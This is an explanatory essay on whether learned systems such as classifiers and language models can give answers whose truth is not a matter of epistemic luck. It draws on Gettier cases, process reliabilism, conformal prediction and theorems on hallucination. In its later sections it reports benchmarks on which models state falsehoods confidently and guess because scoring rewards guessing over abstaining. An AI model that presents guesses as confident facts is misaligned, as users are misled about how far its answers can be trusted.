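# Can learned systems have reliable justifications that exclude epistemic luck?

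## Knowledge, luck and systems that learn from data

Epistemic luck is luck that makes a belief true in a way that keeps it from being knowledge. In the usual example, which Bertrand Russell gave in 1948, a man looks at a stopped clock, thinks it is running, and happens to look when its hands show the right time. He forms a true belief about the time, but he does not know the time. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a chapter of an introductory philosophy textbook, adds the supposition that the clock has been reliable in the past. The man then has a good reason to trust it, but his belief is still true only because of when he looked.

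Learned systems raise the same worry. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data, such as an image classifier or a language model (a program that produces text). People act on these systems' answers, usually without being able to follow how the system produced them. A correct answer may be reliable, like the reading of a working clock, or lucky, like that of a stopped one, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Whether a learned system can have a justification good enough to rule out that kind of luck depends partly on what justification and luck are, and partly on how the systems work.

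### Justified true belief and Gettier's counterexample

Philosophers have long observed that a true belief may fall short of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts a passage in Plato's *Theaetetus* in which Socrates remarks that a jury may reach the right verdict through a clever speech or hearsay, and that the jurors then believe something true without knowing it. Until 1963, most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) thought the missing element was justification. On their analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has a justification for believing it. The third condition is meant to exclude guesses. For example, someone who correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck had a one in 32 chance of being right and no evidence for the guess.

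Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. His argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, although he has never counted them. His belief is therefore true, and by the two assumptions it is justified. He plainly does not know it, because his evidence is about Jones's prospects and coins, while the belief is true because of his own.

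One way to close the gap is to require evidence that guarantees the truth of what it supports. But hardly any evidence about the world does this, so the requirement would rule out almost all everyday and scientific knowledge. Gilbert Harman proposed a weaker requirement, that the reasoning not pass through a falsehood. This excludes Smith's conclusion, which he deduced from a false belief about Jones, but not a case that Brian Skyrms published in 1967. Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, and concludes that the one in his hand will light. It is the brand's first defective match, too impure to light by friction, but a stray burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes it. All of Pete's evidence is true, but his conclusion is true only by luck. This case is more like learned systems than Gettier's own cases are, because learned systems also extend a pattern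 from past examples to a new one. Even if every example is accurate and the pattern is real, the new case may break the pattern and the answer may still be right for some unrelated reason.

### Luck that knowledge tolerates and luck that it does not

Not all luck in the history of a belief prevents it from being knowledge. In 1992 Mylan Engel distinguished evidential luck from veritic luck. A person is evidentially lucky when she has her evidence by luck but, given that evidence, it is no accident that her belief is true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment, and a startled teller sees clearly that he is the president of the bank. She might easily have been looking at her cash drawer, but she still knows who the robber is. A person is veritically lucky when, given her evidence, her belief is true only by luck. Smith and the man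 with the clock are both lucky in this second way.

The boundary is disputed. Harman described a woman, Jill, who reads an accurate newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates have falsely announced on television that he survived. If Jill had turned on her television as she normally does, she would not have known what to believe. Engel's distinction implies that she knows about the assassination, since luck affected only which evidence reached her. Hamid Vahid argued instead that a person also lacks knowledge when she could easily have been unjustified in holding the belief. But his principle would imply that the bank teller lacks knowledge too, because she could easily have missed what justified her belief. That seems a good reason to keep Engel's division and treat veritic luck as the kind that a justification has to exclude.

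A language model can fall on either side of this division. If its training text included a single accurate document about an obscure village, which the developers nearly filtered out, and the model later gives the right founding date because of that document, luck affected only the supply of evidence. If there was no such document and the model's output was one plausible year among dozens, a right answer would be true by luck, as in the stopped clock case. Duncan Pritchard defines veritic luck without referring to evidence. On his version, a true belief is lucky if a belief formed in the same way would have been false in nearly all nearby cases, meaning situations that differ little from the actual one. Pritchard argues that the safety condition excludes this kind of luck, because it requires that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false.

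Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* says that internalists take it to depend only on factors internal to the person, while externalists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, "internal" most often means accessible to the thinker by reflection, and the definitions that Feldman and Conee collect from other writers in *Internalism Defended* also refer to what the believer can access. The best-known externalist view, process reliabilism, holds that a belief's justification depends on whether the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Internalists face the objection that a victim of systematic deception could have exactly the same inner life as a well-placed observer and be wrong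 about nearly everything, so inner states alone do not make truth likely. Externalism connects justification more closely with truth, but it still faces Gettier cases. In an example by William Harper, Smith has a reliably formed belief that Jones owns a Ford. At noon a bomb destroys the car, and at exactly the same moment Jones wins another Ford in a lottery. An hour later Smith's belief is reliably formed and true, but it is true only by luck.

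### How a learned system arrives at an answer

Training starts from a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers supply examples, such as correctly labelled photographs of animals. A program runs each example through the function, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times. Any rule for telling one kind of animal from another is contained in the final values of the parameters, and nobody writes it down. The procedure favours any feature that lowers the error on the examples, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the animal.

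A trained classifier computes a score for each label when given a new photograph. A formula usually makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one, and the program reports the label with the highest score. The arithmetic does not guarantee that a score of 0.93 for "wolf" means a 93 per cent chance of being right. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a well-known classifier for huskies and wolves that relied on the snow in the background, and so labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Durán is concerned with the error, but the classifier's successes are at least as interesting for the study of luck, since a wolf standing in snow would get the right label because of the snow.

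*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) describes how developers train a language model in two stages. They first train a network on internet-scale text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then tune it towards responses that people want. When someone asks the finished model a question, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens involves a hundred draws, each depending on the ones before.

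A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters the draw. The network gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Take an invented case in which the next word should name the capital of Australia, and "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Halving the temperature raises "Canberra" to about 87 per cent, and doubling it lowers the figure to about 51. As the temperature approaches zero the program simply takes the top candidate every time, a policy known as greedy decoding.

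Greedy decoding removes this element of chance and makes an answer repeatable, but the top candidate may still have ranked first for a reason unconnected with the truth. A repeatable answer can therefore be right by luck, as a stopped clock is when it happens to show the correct time. Random sampling adds another source of luck. Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and all ten replies were correct (the ball on the box). When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", eight of the ten replies wrongly favoured balancing the cube on the sphere. A person who asked the reworded question once and received a correct reply would have owed it to the random draw. The ten correct replies to the original wording are harder to judge. They show no sign of chance, yet a change of vocabulary that left the physics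 the same was enough to reverse the usual answer. The test is small and the model dates from 2023, so the result illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

The person who asks the question cannot normally inspect any of this. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gave the standard definition of this epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The same process may therefore be opaque to one person but not to another, or opaque today but not next year. The definition depends heavily on what counts as relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another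 finds it too trivial to state. He was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to go through, and Durán applies the definition to algorithms in general. The definition does not mention truth or luck, so an opaque process may be excellent, while reading a clock that one knows to be broken may be worthless even though one fully understands the process.

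### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a traveller asks a language model what year a bridge opened, gets the right year, and believes it. Whether the answer was lucky depends on the process that produced it. Whether the system knows the year also depends on whatever else knowledge requires, including belief. Whether the traveller knows it also depends on how they came to rely on the system.

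These questions can have different answers. A working thermometer gives a correct reading that is no accident, and the person who reads it learns the temperature even though the thermometer knows nothing. So a user can gain knowledge from an instrument that has none. A user may also lack knowledge when the system's answer was not lucky. If the traveller picked one of ten similar-looking services at random, and the other nine routinely invent dates, the answer was not lucky given the service, but the traveller was arguably lucky in the choice of service. Whether this is luck in the evidence or luck in the truth of the belief depends on whether the choice counts as part of how the traveller formed the belief. If the answer itself was lucky, trusting it sincerely does not help the traveller. Much of the disagreement over what artificial systems know comes from switching between these questions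 without saying so.

### Whether language models believe or know anything

Whether the system knows depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from the philosophical literature and restated each for language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with a plain-language version of each from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

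| Definition | Condition for a language model to know a proposition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model has high confidence in it and in all that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It is true, the model has high confidence in it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
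| Knowledge as basic, with no simpler parts | The model's "knowledge bank" includes it | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | It is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | The model believes it, and believing it probably brings true beliefs on relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

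Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, knows that platypuses are mammals. Its outputs affirmed that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. The researchers concluded that the model fails the true-belief definition, because its beliefs about egg-laying together imply that platypuses are not mammals. They concluded that it meets the predictive definition, because its other beliefs are right most of the time, and the justified-belief definition, because it produced a correct step-by-step explanation when asked.

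Each of these verdicts can be disputed. "Do mammals lay eggs?" is a question about mammals in general, and many people who know what a platypus is would also answer "no". If knowledge required confidence in everything that follows from a belief, people would know very little too. A correct explanation given on request counts as the model's justification only if it is related to why the model gave its answer, and that needs separate evidence. The definitions also differ in how much luck they exclude. The true-belief account excludes guesses because they aren't beliefs, and the justified-belief account excludes them because they aren't justified, but the man with the stopped clock still satisfies the justified-belief account. The virtue definition is the only one of the five whose defender, Linda Zagzebski, used it to answer Gettier. It was the philosophers' favourite and tied for first place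 among the computer scientists. But it is also among the hardest to apply to a network, and Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to test for intellectual virtue in a model's predictions.

The survey also asked whether language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that the models of the day did not and 11 per cent that they did. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. More respondents thought that such models could know things in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists. The survey covered some fifty philosophers and under forty computer scientists in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they were asked about. Perhaps the most important finding is that few respondents (22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer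 scientists) ruled out knowledge in non-human entities altogether, and most of the doubt concerned language models in particular.

Yildirim and Paul, a cognitive scientist and a philosopher, try to locate that doubt. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to give relevant and approximately true responses to a suitably wide range of prompts. This ability may rest on recognising what task a text sets. To predict words well, for example, a model has to learn that a paragraph beginning "In summary" calls for a summary. People, by contrast, ordinarily have "worldly knowledge". They grasp what a proposition is about by using a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the objects and causes it represents. For example, someone can work out from how things move and fall that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball. Yildirim and Paul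 think worldly knowledge is the kind that philosophers have been trying to analyse.

Whether training on text alone can produce any worldly knowledge is an empirical question. The most encouraging result Yildirim and Paul report comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on sequences of legal moves. Researchers could then read the whole board state from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board, which suggests that the network was using the representation. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the training set contained more than a million examples. The evidence available in 2023 for ordinary language was weaker. One study found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between models' internal arrangement of colour words and the arrangement of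 colours in human perception. Yildirim and Paul expected that in most realistic settings language models would have mainly instrumental knowledge, with some partial worldly knowledge.

The same evidence bears on whether learned systems have beliefs. Fierro and colleagues use a working definition on which believing a proposition is just assigning it high confidence relative to the alternatives. By that definition, language models have beliefs, and so does the classifier that relied on the snow. Crispin Sartwell defends a more demanding view, that a belief exists only as part of a system of connected beliefs. The Othello result is evidence for something like such a system in a narrow domain, while the reversal between "ball" and "sphere" is evidence against one for GPT-4 on that topic. Neither result settles the general question, and a person who thinks that belief requires understanding or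 consciousness will find both irrelevant.

### Luck in answers without beliefs

Studying luck in a learned system does not require deciding whether the system has beliefs. An answer is a true or false sentence produced by some process, so one can ask how often that process yields true sentences and whether it could easily have yielded a false one on this occasion. Pritchard's account of veritic luck carries over with little change if "output" replaces "belief" and "process" replaces "way of forming a belief". Engel's account is harder to transfer because it starts from a person's evidence, and it is unclear whether a model's evidence is its training data, the text of the question, or both. Internalist justification transfers least well because it depends on what is accessible to a believer, and a system without beliefs has nothing for such access to justify. Users do have beliefs, though,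 and if a user accepts an output because the system produced it, luck in the output becomes luck in the truth of what the user believes.

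## Reliability and what it is measured over

According to process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that produced it gets things right. Alvin Goldman set out this view in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), starting with the causes of beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur justifiedly believes two things from which a third follows. He believes the third, but only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified because of how he formed it, since he has good grounds but doesn't use them. Goldman then compared processes that people trust with processes that they don't. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce many false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true ones. He concluded that a process's truth ratio, the share of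 its outputs that are true, determines whether the resulting beliefs are justified.

Under the theory, a belief that is not inferred from other beliefs, such as a perceptual belief, is justified if a reliable process produced it. An inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it started from were justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when it starts from truths. A reliable process does not have to produce only true beliefs, so a reliably formed belief can be false, as Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. Goldman left the required truth ratio vague, because the everyday concept of justification is vague, but it must be well above one half.

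### Accuracy as a truth ratio

Goldman's theory fits learned systems well. Developers set aside some labelled examples during training, run the finished system on them, and report the share it gets right, which is a truth ratio. They often know this ratio to a tenth of a per cent, whereas nobody has measured how often human memory is right. The theory also does not require anyone to understand the process, so opacity is no obstacle. Durán's computational reliabilism builds on this feature. Goldman's principle about inference has a counterpart too. A language model that summarises documents accurately is only conditionally reliable, since an accurate summary of a false document is false.

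Goldman was writing about what happens inside a believer's head, but a user's belief also depends on events in a machine. Sanford Goldberg has argued that when one person relies on another's word, the listener's justification similarly depends on what happens in the informant. If the informant's eyesight falls just short of the standard for justification, a listener who accepts the informant's report also lacks justification, however well the listener's own mind is working. By the same reasoning, if a user accepts every output of a system, the truth ratio of the resulting beliefs is the system's accuracy. A user who accepts only some outputs may have a higher or lower ratio.

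A truth ratio can describe the beliefs a process has actually produced or its tendency to produce true ones. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, surgery gives Jones, blind from birth, perfect sight. He wakes, mistakes a lifelike stuffed cat for a real one, and dies of fright. Every belief his sight gave him was false, although it worked properly. Reliability therefore has to concern what a process would do over some range of situations, and a test score is evidence about what it would do.

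Whether a process counts as reliable can depend on the range of cases over which it is measured. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who attend a screening clinic are ill, and that a detector outputs "healthy" for everyone. The detector is 98 per cent accurate at the clinic, but it would be only 70 per cent accurate on a hospital ward where 30 per cent of people are ill. A healthy patient at the clinic who believes the result has a true belief from a process with a high truth ratio, although nothing about the patient affected the output. To avoid being misled by accuracy, engineers also report the share of ill people the detector identifies as ill (here none) and the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy (here all), but neither figure is the truth ratio that Goldman's theory uses.

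### One proposition or many

Epistemologists distinguish global from local reliability. A process is globally reliable if it does well over the many propositions on which people use it, and locally reliable if it does well on the particular proposition in question. Process reliabilism is a global theory, but Goldman's earlier account of perceptual knowledge, from 1976, was local. It says that a person knows something only if there is no relevant alternative situation in which they would have an experience just like the actual one, form the same belief, and be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this account with Henry, who is driving through a district full of barn façades and happens to point at the one real barn. His eyesight is globally reliable, but he cannot distinguish this barn from the façades around it, so by the 1976 account he does not know that it is a barn.

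A learned system can also have global reliability without local reliability, or the reverse. The classifier that relied on snow could have been right about nearly all the animals in its test and still have been useless for telling whether the animal in one snowy photograph was a wolf. A language model that is poor at chemistry may still give the boiling point of water correctly however anyone asks. Benchmark scores measure global reliability, but a user with one question wants to know about local reliability.

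### The generality problem

A truth ratio belongs to a type of process, which can happen repeatedly, and not to the single run of a system that produces an answer. Each run belongs to many types, so reliabilism has to specify which one counts. Goldman noticed this generality problem in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998 with the case of Smith, who looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used can be classed as perception, as vision, or as the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. These types probably differ in reliability, and picking one seems arbitrary.

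Suppose a nurse asks a language model whether two uncommon drugs interact, and it answers correctly. Suppose also that the model is right on 93 per cent of all questions, 85 per cent of medical questions, 60 per cent of questions about uncommon drugs, and 97 per cent of runs of this exact prompt. If justification requires a process that is right at least 80 per cent of the time, the answer is justified when the process is described as the model answering questions in general, medical questions or this prompt, but not when it is described as the model answering questions about uncommon drugs. All four descriptions are accurate. Measuring reliability over this prompt alone has a further problem, because under greedy decoding the model would return the same answer every time. Its accuracy on the prompt would be either 100 per cent or zero, so every correct answer, even a lucky one, would count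 as reliably produced.

The choice of type matters most when errors cluster. Consider a system that is 98 per cent accurate on nine tenths of cases and 68 per cent accurate on the remaining tenth. Among 1,000 cases it makes 18 errors in the larger group and 32 in the smaller, so it is 95 per cent accurate overall, but nearly two thirds of its errors are in the smaller group. Real systems have shown larger gaps. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found that one of them was right about more than 99 per cent of lighter-skinned men and about 65 per cent of darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure for everyone, though correct, would have understated the program's accuracy for the men and overstated it for the women.

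Some replies identify the relevant process type by how the process works. James Beebe proposed starting with the algorithm that produced the belief, then narrowing the class of its uses until no further factor would make a difference to the truth ratio. Dutant and Olsson proved that this rule either fails to give a determinate result or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true. The always-healthy detector illustrates the second outcome. Whether the patient is ill makes a great difference to the truth ratio, so the rule separates healthy patients from ill ones. The detector then counts as perfectly reliable for every healthy patient, where its verdict is true, and perfectly unreliable for every ill one, where its verdict is false.

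Jack Lyons avoids this result by counting only factors that affect the processing itself in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. A patient's illness makes no difference to what the always-healthy detector does, so it isn't a factor, and the detector keeps its single truth ratio of 98 per cent. Language models are harder to classify this way. Every token of a prompt affects the computation in a lawlike way, so if each token counts as a factor, the type covers only that prompt. If the prompt counts as the input to a fixed algorithm, the type covers everything the model does. Lyons's rule gives a clearer result for the user's side of the process. The nurse's own thinking is much the same whether the model is answering about aspirin or about an obscure drug, so the type is "believing this model", and its truth ratio is 93 per cent.

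Erik Olsson appeals instead to how people ordinarily describe forming beliefs. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people overwhelmingly name objects at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". They did so in at least 530 of 540 responses in one study. Martin Jönsson later showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. People tended to choose the same verbs, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements of justification. This is good evidence about how people apply the word "justified", but agreement on a description doesn't make it the one that matters for truth. People would presumably say that the nurse "asked the chatbot", and under that description the chatbot's answers about uncommon drugs get the same truth ratio as its answers about the capital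 of France.

Some reliabilists reply that every theory of justified belief faces this problem. Juan Comesaña argues that any such theory needs the basing relation, which holds between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, and that saying what a belief is based on raises the same difficulty. If rival theories may take basing for granted, reliabilists may use it to define types of belief-forming process. The nurse's type is then something like "believing that these drugs interact because the model says so". Goldman makes a related point with the example of Geraldine, who makes more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that she is using some reliable process without being able to specify it. Both replies help defend reliabilism against its competitors, but they don't settle the nurse's case. Henry is confident about Geraldine's shots in general,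 while the nurse needs to know whether this question is like the ones on which the model succeeds.

Another approach keeps the type broad but restricts the situations in which its reliability is measured. Peter Graham and Jarrett Leplin both tie reliability to normal conditions. For a learned system, the natural candidates are conditions like those in the training data, but training data can omit normal cases. When Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of ordinary vehicles in 2019, a leading image classifier mislabelled 97 per cent of the possible poses. The period of measurement also matters because, as Matthew Frise has pointed out, a process such as weather forecasting can be more reliable at one time than at another. A language model whose parameters never change becomes less reliable over time about who holds a public office.

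None of these replies identifies one correct type for the nurse's answer, which is a serious gap in a theory that defines justification by reliability. The gap is less serious for a person deciding whether to rely on a system, who can follow Hans Reichenbach's general advice about probabilities and use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. But the relevant class then depends on which tests people have run, whereas Goldman conceives of reliability as a fact about the process, whether or not anyone has tested it.

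### What a test can guarantee

The evidence that a system is reliable over a class of cases depends on how many of those cases testers have checked. Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37 per cent for an error rate of 0.1 per cent and just under 5 per cent for an error rate of 0.3 per cent. The upper limit on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 0.3 per cent. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

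This holds only if the testers drew the questions independently from the same population that the system will face in use, and it applies only to that population as a whole. If 100 of the 1,000 questions were about uncommon drugs, the test limits the error rate on uncommon drugs to about 3 per cent. If only one question was relevantly like the nurse's, the limit for questions of that kind is 95 per cent. A narrower type of question is more relevant to a particular answer, but the evidence about it is weaker.

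Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the true one in at least, say, 95 per cent of cases. For an image classifier, the method might use 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training. Each photograph gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a new photograph, the method scores every possible label in the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the 950th smallest of the 999 scores. The set may contain only "wolf" for a clear picture, or both "wolf" and "husky" for a blurred one.

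If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true label is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the first 950, in which case the set includes the true label. The proof holds even for a bad classifier, although the sets it produces will be large.

The 95 per cent is an average over cases. Sets that include the truth 98 per cent of the time for nine tenths of cases, and 68 per cent of the time for the rest, still meet the guarantee. Calibrating separately within each group corrects this if someone has identified the group beforehand and collected enough examples from it. Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual case, but Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully achieve this without assumptions about how the data are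 distributed. Where cases vary so finely that none recurs exactly, a method that guaranteed 95 per cent for every case without such assumptions would have to include each possible label at least 95 per cent of the time for almost every case, so its sets would give the user almost no information.

A world could differ from ours only in the correct label for photographs extremely similar to the new one. The 999 examples almost certainly include none of those photographs, so the data would look the same in both worlds. A method that has to succeed in both must usually include both labels in its answer, and the same reasoning applies to every other label. A useful guarantee for a single answer therefore requires an assumption about the world, such as that very similar photographs have the same label. Such assumptions are often true, but whether luck is excluded in a particular case then depends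 on whether the assumption holds around that case, which an average over other cases can't establish.

### A lower limit on errors in language models

There are also theorems about how low a language model's error rate can go. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement of this kind. Most of their assumptions favour the model. Every training document is true, states at most one such fact, and is drawn independently from a source that never changes. The model generates text without a prompt. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and no unseen statement is much more probable than the rest.

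The result concerns models that are calibrated, in the sense that the statements they generate with a given probability turn up about that often in the source. Suppose that a fifth of the facts in the training data occur there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of the facts in further documents from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to match this by giving about a fifth of its probability to statements it has never met. The training data do not show which of these are true, and nearly all of them are false, so about a fifth of what the model generates will be hallucination. In full, with at least 99 per cent probability over training sets,

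hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for large collections and for kinds of fact that offer many ways of being wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may decline to answer. They compared generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting an answer as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that the rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate of misjudgements, minus corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers relative to invalid ones. Spelling follows learnable patterns, so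 misjudgements are rare and the lower bound on generated errors is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data occur only once, a model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after its first stage of training.

That last figure is approximate. Under the formula for arbitrary facts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), 20 per cent becomes about 19 per cent with a billion training examples and under 8 per cent with a million, before any allowance for miscalibration. The limit also does not cover facts that occur repeatedly. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest, but they have often invented book and article references, which usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a different cause, that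 a neural network stores titles less dependably than a database. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of the original theorem, reports that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data, so the formula does not predict any particular model's error rate.

The theorems count only false outputs as errors, so they leave out guesses that happen to be true. The 2026 paper includes a matching upper limit, by which some calibrated models have an error rate no higher than the share of facts seen once, minus a small term. For birthdays the small term is one 365th of that share, because a random guess is right one time in 365. A model that made up dates for 3,650 people would be right about ten of them, and the theorem would not count those ten as errors, although they are clear cases of veritic luck. The original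 framework would classify some lucky truths as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no independent notion of truth and treats as fact whatever the source of the documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

### Abstaining

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would decline many questions that the training data answer, which would make it so badly calibrated that the limit no longer constrains it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accordingly says that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no discoverable answer. Kalai and Vempala similarly expected that later stages of training would reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

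Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only improve a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If an abstention earns 0.75 of a point, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

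Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models from late 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results in per cent, first for the model alone and then with the safeguard. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores, which were rounded, so they may be off by a point or two.

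| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 28, then 9 | 1, then 30 | 72, then 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 44, then 14 | 7, then 44 | 53, then 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 47, then 15 | 4, then 49 | 51, then 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 30, then 20 | 33, then 46 | 55, then 63 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised the truth ratio of the answers it did give. The truth ratio matters more to a reliabilist, because an abstention gives the user nothing to believe. GPT-5's truth ratio rose from just over half to three quarters. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday questions, but they show that reliability can rise while accuracy falls. When the researchers stated the scoring rule and set the penalty for an error at three points or more, all four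 models without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

More recent figures come from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), which put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with search and extended reasoning switched off. The questions were meant to lie beyond a model's knowledge and concerned invented people and places, events after its training data ended, very obscure facts, and details deleted from a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86 per cent of the questions and stated a falsehood without qualification on 11 per cent. The rate of unqualified falsehoods was 16 per cent for Claude 5 Sonnet, 32 for DeepSeek V4, 63 for GPT-5.4-mini and 65 for GPT-4o mini. An automatic classifier labelled the answers, and a check against human coders indicated that it exaggerates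 the differences between models. The 14 models also did not include the strongest of the day. Even so, the models evidently differed widely in how readily they guessed on the same questions.

The questions about events after the training data ended are especially relevant to luck. Across the 14 models, 4.8 per cent of the replies to them were unqualified and correct, or about 500 replies. Some were probably sound extrapolations, such as naming a strong favourite who then won. Others must have been guesses that came true. Şenol and colleagues did not try to separate the two, and no one could do so from a count of correct answers alone.

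### Luck in a reliable process

Goldman never claimed that reliability excludes luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in the 1979 paper as saying that justified beliefs may still fall short of knowledge, either because they are false or because they fail some further requirement of the kind Gettier's cases call for. In learned systems, a good truth ratio can conceal many lucky answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It has learned the answers to 900 and gives them correctly, and it guesses the other 100 with even odds. It will be right about 950 times, an accuracy of 95 per cent, and about 50 of its correct answers will be guesses. If the process type is "this system", each of the 950 comes from a process that is 95 per cent reliable. A user who relied on one of those 50 guesses would have a true belief that is justified by Goldman's standard but could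 just as well have been false.

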